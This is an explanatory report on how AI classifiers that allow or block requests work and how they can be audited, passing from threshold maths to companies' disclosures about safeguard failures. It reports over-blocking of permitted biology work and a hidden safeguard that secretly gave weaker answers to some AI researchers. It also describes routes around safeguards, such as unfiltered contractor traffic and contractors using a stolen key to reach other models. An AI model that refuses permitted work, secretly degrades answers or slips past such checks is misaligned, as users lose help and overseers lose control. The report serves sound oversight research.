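# Who audits the AI classifiers that allow or block requests and posts

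## What gatekeeper models do and what it means to audit one

A gatekeeper model is any AI classifier whose output allows, blocks or reroutes a request, an answer or a post. Most are either guard models or moderation classifiers. Guard models screen what goes into or comes out of a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Moderation classifiers score what people post on a platform, and platforms often rent them as an online service. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes the job as reading a piece of content, deciding whether it is safe and, if it is not, naming the policy it breaks.

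The company that builds or serves a gatekeeper model is its provider, and the company that puts it into a product is the deployer. One company can be both. When they are different companies, a user whose message is blocked has to complain to a deployer that did not write the rules and may never have seen an error rate. The same classifier, or a similar one, may also be used in many other products, which then share its mistakes. Anyone auditing a classifier needs to know how it reaches a verdict, because it can go wrong at several points, and different people control them.

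### One request, from prompt to verdict

A student using a study app built on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, might ask how a snake toxin lowers blood pressure. In a typical design, an input guard first screens the question for prohibited requests and for attempts to trick the main model into bypassing its safeguards. Blocking a question here saves the cost of running the main model. If the question passes, the main model writes an answer, and an output guard screens it because an innocent-looking question can still lead to a harmful answer. Some products screen only the questions or only the answers.

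Anthropic's researchers have merged the two checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads the prompt and then keeps rereading the whole exchange as the answer appears, so it judges each part of the reply together with the question and can stop an answer partway through. Running a large classifier over every message is expensive, so the researchers first screen every exchange with a linear probe, a small formula applied to the main model's internal activations, and pass only suspicious exchanges to a stronger, more expensive check. Google DeepMind has built something similar. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews how the large laboratories screen traffic, reports that DeepMind's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a bigger model and that the whole system costs roughly a fiftieth as much to run as the bigger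 model alone. A flag from the probe only sends an exchange on for further checking, so anyone counting flags has to know which stage produced them.

If the final check flags the student's question, the app receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a category ("bio" in this case) and a sentence of explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The refusal stands if the app's developer has done nothing. If the developer has switched on fallback, Anthropic sends the flagged request to a less capable model, and the response names the model that answered.

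By contrast, Anthropic's own apps switch flagged conversations to a weaker model by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this works for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The user gets a notice when the switch happens, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The checks also cover files, memory and search results, so an uploaded PDF can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. A few requests, including attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, get no fallback.

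### Platforms, training data and agents

Social platforms handle a larger volume, and people still review some of the decisions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which small, fast models handle most posts, language models handle ambiguous ones, such as sarcasm or culturally specific insults, and human reviewers handle appeals and the posts that the models flag.

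Gatekeepers also check the fine-tuning of models. When customers of the large cloud companies fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples, a classifier inspects those examples first. At Microsoft, the training job fails if the data contain harmful content above a set severity, and the trained model must pass another test before the customer can deploy it. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft's support forum for help because the check had rejected violent text that Ayala's organisation needed to build its own classifier. The organisation already had permission to change the content filters on deployed models. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the fine-tuning check refused a file even though the company's public moderation service had flagged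 none of the training examples in it. These are only two customers' accounts, but they suggest that passing one of a provider's gatekeepers is poor evidence of passing the next.

The newest use of gatekeeper models is approving an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a user's computer, and it used to ask permission for the risky ones. Users said yes 93% of the time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes these decisions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks whatever goes beyond what the user authorised. The engineers withhold the agent's explanations from the classifier because a persuasive one could sway its decision. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans.

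### From written policy to score to threshold

Each of these verdicts starts from a written policy. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff write rules that separate allowed from prohibited content, build training examples from those rules, train the classifier on the examples, and then test where its boundary lies. Some other guards take the policy as text input each time they run, so a deployer can change the rules without retraining the model.

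A gatekeeper model generally outputs a score, and the product blocks content that scores above a set threshold. OpenAI's free moderation model returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says the scores are meant to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. A deployer can therefore ignore the flags and set its own thresholds, strict for threats and looser for violent fiction, but choosing them well is harder. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asks how to choose thresholds, and a reply points out that OpenAI does not return the cut-off behind its own flag, so developers have to guess.

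The standard method, according to *ConformalGuard* (2026), is to tune the threshold on a validation sample. Cunningham's team did a version of this, setting an early system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The resulting error rate depends partly on the sample. In an experiment reported in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), several classifiers set to flag 1% of benign WildChat prompts flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of benign prompts from another public collection at the same thresholds. A deployer whose users write differently from the provider's test users should expect a different error rate, possibly two or three times the advertised one.

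Some guards lack a usable threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were zero or one, so moving the threshold between them would change very few verdicts. With false alarms capped at one percent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches.

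### Two kinds of error, and why most blocks can be wrong

Over-blocking means blocking acceptable content, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that are blocked. Under-blocking means letting prohibited content through, and the false negative rate is the share of prohibited items that get through. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal when harmful requests are rare.

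A guard that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of acceptable ones can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, the guard stops 950 of them and misses 50. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 acceptable requests, or 9,990. Of its 10,940 blocks, 950 are correct, which is under 9%.

In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, the guard catches a share *r* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then

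share of blocks that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. On a test set that is half harmful, 99% of the same guard's blocks would be correct. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which roughly 7% are toxic, the figure would be about 88%. The F1 score, a common headline number that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, should therefore be read with caution, because it changes with the mix of the test set even if the guard stays the same. Artificial Analysis ranks guards by F1 in a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards are among those tested. It also reports the shares of unsafe content caught and safe content allowed, which are the right numbers to use in a calculation like the one above.

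Small increases in the false positive rate also create a lot of extra work. *ConformalGuard* gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts at a 1% false positive rate, and 750 at 1.5%. A test on balanced data would barely show the difference.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the guard from the example, and the other two rows show how it might perform at a lower and a higher threshold. All the rates are invented.

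| Threshold | Harmful stopped | Harmful missed | Acceptable blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Claude Code's approval classifier shows the same trade-off in measured results, although its designers add a second stage instead of moving a threshold as in the table. The quick first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecked every flagged action, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The 0.4% figure comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, but the 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so a single case changes it by almost two percentage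 points.

Whether 17% is bad depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions where one permission prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is wide enough that carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

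The right balance also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Artificial Analysis suggests leaning permissive for consumer chat and creative tools and restrictive for clinical products or child safety. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for one local language context, reports that false positives in the developers' field deployments hurt the user experience and drove up maintenance costs. Fallback makes over-blocking less harmful because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. In Claude Code, the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongful block.

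When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It put the share of sessions that triggered any of the model's safeguards at under 5% on average. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Retraining is better than moving a threshold because a classifier that separates harmful from harmless content more sharply can reduce one type of error without raising the other by as much. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the tradeoff for another new classifier was more flags on routine coding and debugging.

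Neither a drop in fallbacks nor a low flag rate measures how often a classifier is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million, so its over-blocking rate was at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed. If 1,000 of the million had been harmful, it would have let at least half of them through.

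### Whose rules and whose labels

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which requests were harmful. If a virologist asks Fable 5 for help with legitimate vaccine research and gets a weaker model, the virologist would call that a false positive. But it is a correct block under Anthropic's policy, which covers dual-use research (work that could serve a cure or a weapon) no matter who is asking. Two auditors could read the same logs and report very different false positive rates without either making a mistake, if one applied the virologist's standard and the other applied Anthropic's.

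The labels are unreliable even when everyone agrees on the policy. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which human annotators reached only moderate agreement on subtly toxic statements, and another in which annotators' psychological traits predicted how many messages they marked as harmful. Using language models as annotators doesn't remove the problem. Kath and colleagues also review work in which some models consistently labelled too little as abusive across several datasets, while others consistently labelled too much.

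Benchmarks can also test a guard against labels that follow a different policy from the one it was given. For guards that accept a policy at the moment of use, Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy per mechanism and applied it to three datasets that other people had labelled using different definitions. Some of the measured errors probably reflect that difference. A careful auditor would state the policy, identify who applied the labels and report how often the labellers disagreed, because a guard can hardly be expected to agree with the labels more often than the labellers agree with each other.

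### Who answers for a wrong block

The provider controls the classifier, the categories and usually the threshold, while the deployer controls what happens after the verdict. OpenAI tells developers to use its moderation results to enforce their own application's policy, whether by filtering content, sending it to human review or acting against accounts. Deployers can make mistakes at this step even when the classifier works as documented. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, a model's refusal can itself trigger a flag, so a deployer that deletes every flagged answer will sometimes delete a refusal and leave the user with no response.

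Anthropic set the boundary that blocked the student's question, and the app's developer decided whether there was a fallback. The developer may also pay for the mistake, because Anthropic bills for some refusals that arrive before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives. In Claude Code, Anthropic and the customer each control part of the classifier's prompt, so either could cause a wrong verdict. Anthropic's instructions on how to interpret actions and consent are fixed, but customers can edit the lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions.

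Users have the least control. On Anthropic's apps they can reword the message, turn off automatic switching, report a mistaken block or, if they do security or biology work, apply to a verification programme for looser safeguards. They cannot see the score or the threshold, so a complaint that "the filter is broken" may be about the provider's rules, how the classifier applies them or the deployer's settings. An audit that covers only one of these can pass a product that is failing its users.

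### What counts as an audit

An audit is a measurement against a stated standard by someone to whom the provider must answer. The standard might be a law, the provider's published policy or a specific claim about error rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that standards are met. Much useful testing falls short of this. A researcher can send a thousand posts to a moderation service and publish the error rate, but the provider can ignore the result. *Making Audits Meaningful* (Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar) distinguishes audits as a tool of regulators from such outside data-gathering, and also from notices to users and transparency reports, neither of which lets a regulator into the company. Common usage is looser, and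 people call a test in which the examiner can only submit inputs and read outputs a black-box audit, whether or not anyone must answer to the examiner.

Internal auditors work for the provider and should have the most access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) starts from the professional norm that internal auditors have unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff. Their weakness is that their employer owns the model they audit.

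In a commissioned audit, the provider chooses the outside auditors and usually pays them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's approval classifier in a two-week pilot. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Withholding the attacks is a safeguard because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. But it does not address who decides what to test, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

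A third-party audit is done by someone who is neither the provider nor the deployer. Commissioned work can qualify, but full independence requires more. Brundage's group wants disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Even an independent auditor can see almost nothing of what it is auditing. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues recall that in 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to submit to outside audits of how it oversaw app developers' security practices. The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, referred in its report only to policies that Facebook had already made public.

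An auditor's findings depend on how much of the system it can access. With verdicts alone, it can run a labelled test set and count errors, or send pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention and see whether the verdict changes. But it can't distinguish a message that scored just under the threshold from one that scored near zero. With scores, it can do so, and can also calculate how often the model would wrongly block or wrongly allow messages at every possible threshold. With the weights (the model's parameters), it can run any number of tests in private on a copy that nobody can alter midway. Anyone can do this with an open-weight guard, though the auditor can't learn from the weights what threshold a particular deployer has set. The training data and written policy help the auditor determine whether an error came from the policy, the training labels or the model's learning.

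Logs of real traffic are the only direct evidence of how often a deployed guard blocks acceptable requests, but they are much less useful for finding harmful requests it allows. In the worked example, the guard allows 989,060 requests, of which 50 are harmful, so a reviewer sampling allowed requests at random would read about 20,000 for each harmful one found. Auditors studying under-blocking therefore mostly have to supply their own harmful examples, and their results depend on how good those examples are.

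Giving auditors access also carries risks for the provider. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* treats technical information as the most dangerous to expose, but finds that an auditor without it can give no assurance about the model itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor accepted without checking. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

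They also want findings to expire, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too. They wrote this about the most capable general-purpose models, but it applies at least as well to guards. An auditor could check every setting in the student's study app, find the fallback correctly configured and the refusal message clear, and still not know how often the underlying classifier is wrong.

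## What companies disclose about their own classifiers

The provider of a gatekeeper model holds the logs, rules and test results, so an auditor usually has to start with what the provider has published. Large AI companies publish system cards (long safety reports that accompany a new model), risk reports, announcements and help pages. In these documents, a company may disclose that it uses a classifier but keep the rules private, or publish the rules without the threshold, version or error rates. It may also leave out the times when the classifier failed.

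Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 concerns Anthropic. Between June and August it apologised for hiding a safeguard from users, narrowed an unusually broad biology classifier, and admitted that its filters against biological weapons had not run on a large amount of traffic for eleven months.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights, but only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs) and the development of frontier AI.

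A user whose biology question triggered a classifier got a weaker model and a notice. If someone asked for help with frontier AI development, Fable 5 would still have answered, but less well and without a notice. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the original card, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". According to a longer extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the prompt, apply steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. The targets included work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning chips.

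Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The burden on those organisations could have been heavy. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from that 0.1%, at least 30% of those organisations' requests would have received a weakened answer. AI laboratories probably send much more traffic than the average customer, which would lower the percentage. The estimate was a forecast of how often the safeguard would act and did not cover how often it would act on the wrong request.

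Outsiders learned about the safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a backlash began within hours of the release.

Anthropic argued for the restriction because helping other developers build powerful models faster could spread the risks of such models to companies without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier can stop some of the people most willing to break that ban.

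*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it hid the restriction to release it sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target and ship quickly "with very few false positives". The explanation does not settle whether hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat.

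Some of the critics Goldman quotes objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to cutting-edge models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the "secret sabotage" supported the claim that companies hype AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on scientists who build AI to study diseases such as Alzheimer's.

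On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now openly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests did. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is more sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that the company had legitimate reasons to keep competitors from using the model this way and corrected a serious mistake within 48 hours.

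Making the classifiers visible also has a downside for users. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that they might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. This fits the company's explanation for the secrecy, since a safeguard that people can probe may need to block more than the content it is meant to catch. But neither statement gave a false positive rate for either the hidden or the visible version, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the increase was.

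The hidden version would also have been hard to check through complaints. Without a fallback notice, which lets users report mistakes, a researcher who got a mediocre answer would probably have blamed the model or the prompt, so Anthropic would have received few reports of wrongful interventions even if there had been many. It would also have been difficult to find the safeguard by experiment, because the obvious test is to compare Fable 5's and Mythos 5's answers to the same AI-development tasks, which requires access to Mythos 5 and only works if Mythos 5 lacks the safeguard.

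By 11 June Anthropic had revised the system card. A changelog records that the company changed both the safeguard and its description. The card still discusses concerns about the model's welfare under the initial version, but the section on new safeguards no longer contains the 0.03% estimate or the list of techniques. Readers who want the original wording have to rely on copies people made in the first two days.

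### Fewer fallbacks after the biology update

Anthropic disclosed the biology classifier and explained why the launch version was so broad. Its tests suggested that the model could help a malicious user in ways that no other source could, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company also acknowledges in the system card that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

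In its August announcement, Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, clearly benign, and a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but that it blocks anyway. At launch the margin was very wide. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses and taking comments from experts inside and outside the company. People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Anthropic concedes that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research.

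The resulting 85% fall in biology fallbacks is good news for users, but the count includes both mistaken and correct blocks. The invented figures below show two updates that each cut fallbacks by 85%, assuming the traffic and the definition of prohibited content stay the same.

| | At launch | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable requests blocked | 900 | 50 | 110 |
| Prohibited requests blocked | 100 | 100 | 40 |
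| Total fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Prohibited requests newly missed | | 0 | 60 |

A company could truthfully announce "85% fewer fallbacks" after either Update A or Update B. Update A removes only mistakes, while Update B removes most of the mistakes but also lets through 60 prohibited requests that the launch classifier caught.

If prohibited requests made up more than 15% of the fallbacks at launch, the new classifier must be letting some of them through, because the 85% reduction leaves too few fallbacks to include them all. Fable 5's launch setting was so broad that the share may well have been below 15%, and in that case the update need not have let any more prohibited requests through. Anthropic hasn't said what the share was. Its staff also rewrote the rules, so some requests that used to count as prohibited may now be acceptable, and letting those through would not be an error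 under the new policy.

In the announcement, Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no figure for missed harmful requests. "Generally" could mean that the classifier catches 99% of such content or 80%, a difference that matters a great deal for a safeguard against biological weapons.

The classifier is also hard to follow from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, says in its summary that the model has the same biological safeguards the company deployed with Fable 5. By then Fable 5 had run with two different biology classifiers, and the sentence could refer to either. On cybersecurity, the summary reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more triggering than on Opus 5, and it gives no rates.

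Anthropic has published more useful evidence about its cybersecurity classifiers. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5, with its safeguards on, scored about the same as Opus 4.8. If the classifiers had missed many of the test tasks, Fable 5 would have answered those itself and scored closer to Mythos 5, so the result suggests that the classifiers catch most undisguised cyber tasks. The same comparison for biology, before and after the August update, would be good evidence of whether that classifier still catches obvious cases. It would show less about skilled attackers, who, Anthropic warns, would make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

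### Eleven months of contractor traffic

Fable 5's fallback rates describe traffic that passed through a classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a large amount of earlier traffic had not passed through one.

Anthropic pays outside workers to compare its models' answers and test the models for safety problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) details what the company's August Risk Report disclosed about the human feedback platforms these workers use. Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not screen anything sent through the platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

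The cause was a flag, intended only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging on the contractor platforms. As a result, the traffic, in Anthropic's words, "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic also deliberately exempts some users from classifier restrictions on model output, as its safeguards plan provides.

The loss of logging probably helps explain why the gap lasted so long. Anthropic's plan combines real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that search for attempts to bypass them and can catch what they miss. In this case, one flag disabled both. The raw transcripts survived, but nobody would have had a reason to search them unless they already suspected a problem.

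Anthropic also had not vetted the people involved. It left that to the vendors that employed them. It now acknowledges that many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers in its threat model, people with a basic technical background who want to make a known weapon. In a footnote, it says that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, a tester who tries to provoke harmful answers.

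After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message humans sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. Staff then read some of the flagged transcripts.

| Source of flagged transcripts | Flagged | Reported as read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
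| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations that could have been dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The scan is good evidence against widespread, blatant misuse, because fifty thousand people openly asking for weapons would have produced more than 62 unexplained transcripts. It is much weaker evidence that nobody misused the access. The Next Web's account gives no miss rate for Sonnet 5 on this task, so the 1,197 flagged transcripts are a minimum. A scan of human messages will also tend to miss people who ask innocent-looking questions and get harmful answers.

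The review of the red-teaming transcripts is a bigger weakness. Anthropic had conceded that a red-teaming job was a plausible way for an attacker to gain access, and an attacker hired as a red-teamer would send requests much like everyone else's. Yet the reported review covered only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, a standard 95% confidence calculation allows for up to 34 concerning ones among the 378. There were probably far fewer, because red-teamers are paid to write alarming requests, but the review can't establish that.

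The gap also undermined an earlier safety rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included real-time classifiers and the manual vetting of users exempt from them. Neither covered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic later admitted that the February report had not considered those platforms at all. In August the company raised its assessment of the February risk to "low".

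The correction came in the report published on 14 August, about four months after the gap ended in April. Anthropic released Fable 5 in between. The June system card rated the same category of risk for Mythos 5 as "low but still not negligible" and cited the most recent Risk Report for the reasons, although the rating in that report was "very low". The new wording may simply reflect a more capable model. Either way, a reader comparing the two documents could have noticed the changed rating but would not have learned about the contractors from that passage.

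Even in August the disclosure was easy to miss. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased model and a higher rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Most coverage also focused on misalignment, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlighted the classifier gap and called the changed February rating a quiet retroactive downgrade.

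Anthropic concluded from the episode that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route with no classifier on it, rather than a prompt that fools one. A company can pay experts to attack a classifier for thousands of hours without learning anything about traffic that never reaches it.

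### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

Developers learn more about each verdict from OpenAI's moderation service than from Fable 5's biology fallback. They get category scores, though not OpenAI's own threshold, and can identify the release by a dated model name. But the documentation covers only this service, so it could do little to help the customer whose training file failed a different OpenAI check.

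The 8% of traffic that Google DeepMind's probe passes to a bigger model is useful for estimating running costs, but it isn't a false positive rate. It also doesn't show how many harmful exchanges are in the 92% that the probe lets past.

Meta releases the weights of its Llama Guard models along with definitions of the categories they screen for, and Google has done much the same with its ShieldGemma models. Outsiders can measure these models' error rates themselves. But the releases don't reveal which classifier, version or threshold a company runs in its own products, so even a careful audit of Llama Guard could be a poor guide to how Instagram moderates posts.

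Anthropic stands out most for reporting its own failures. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. OpenAI, Google and Meta may have looked for failures and found none, found some and kept them private, or never looked. It would be unfair to rank Anthropic's safeguards below theirs because it has admitted more failures, and a company that expected to be judged that way would have a good reason to stop looking for them.

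Companies also publish counts of what their classifiers find. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. The classifier evidently finds material that hash matching can't. To judge its accuracy, a reader would need to know how many of the 2,018 reports were correct and how much material the classifier missed.

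Counts of known misuse have a similar limitation. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not Fable 5. Fable 5 may be absent because its stricter safeguards deterred or stopped attackers, or because attackers used it without Anthropic noticing. It was also available for less than three months of that period.

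Most of these published numbers, including the 0.03% of traffic and the 85% fall in fallbacks, measure what a classifier did or was likely to do. They are easy to produce because nobody has to judge whether each decision was right. To calculate error rates, people have to label examples and argue about the labels, and the results can embarrass the company.

Anthropic has nevertheless published some miss rates, including 17% for Claude Code's approval classifier. The August Risk Report also gives results for monitors that review AI agents' actions inside the company after the fact and don't block anything. Mowshowitz reports that a second stage of filtering cuts their false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discards most of the true positives. These figures show that Anthropic is willing to publish unflattering miss rates for some of its systems, which makes the lack of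 one for the biology update more noticeable.

### Checking a company's account from outside

Admissions against a company's own interest deserve considerable trust. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing 133 million unfiltered exchanges, and it described the flag and the missing logs in enough detail for other companies to act. Its reassurances need more checking, because Anthropic chose the search method, supplied the model that searched and employed the people who read the results.

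An outside reader can check some claims using the documents alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey had too small a sample and that its questions were too coarse.

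A review of this kind can expose a weak argument, but it is unlikely to find something the authors didn't know to mention. The February report left out the contractor platforms, so even an expert reading its section on biological weapons line by line would have had no reason to ask about them. To find the gap, an auditor would have needed a list of every route by which people reach the models. The auditor could then have sent a harmless test message through each route, one that the classifier should always block, and checked that it was blocked and logged. The message would have been neither blocked nor logged on the contractor platforms. The test is simple, but only someone with access to the company's internal systems could run it on every route.

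Redactions further limit what outside readers can learn. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports with sensitive details removed, such as information about training methods. For the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code and had it look for omissions. The review took 24 minutes. It called the report largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had redacted one incident in full when it could have published a more abstract version. No outsider had done an equivalent review, although Anthropic had authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request an external review.

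To check the biology update, an auditor would need the old and new classifiers, both sets of rules and a collection of harmful requests that Anthropic hadn't used in training. Running the requests through both versions would show whether the update that cut fallbacks by 85% also let more harmful requests through. An outsider could send test questions through the public product and note which ones trigger a fallback, but couldn't compare the results with the launch version, which is no longer available. Sending convincing requests for help with biological weapons could also get their account banned.

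Outsiders sometimes notice what a company's own monitoring has missed. In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets software call a model. They had used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, and no biological classifier was blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been possible for several weeks, including about two weeks for Mythos Preview.

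## Black-box audits of commercial moderation services

Researchers need an account and a budget for a black-box audit, but not the provider's cooperation, so they can measure error rates that a company has chosen not to publish. Most published audits of this kind look for bias, where a service makes more mistakes on content about some groups of people than about others.

In 2018 Dixon and colleagues showed that a toxicity classifier often mislabeled harmless comments containing words such as "gay" as toxic, because those words were common in the toxic comments it had learned from. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers also misjudged African-American English. Much of this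 early work used models researchers could run themselves. Commercial providers then had several years to fix a well-known fault before anyone tested their services systematically.

### Measuring bias from the outside

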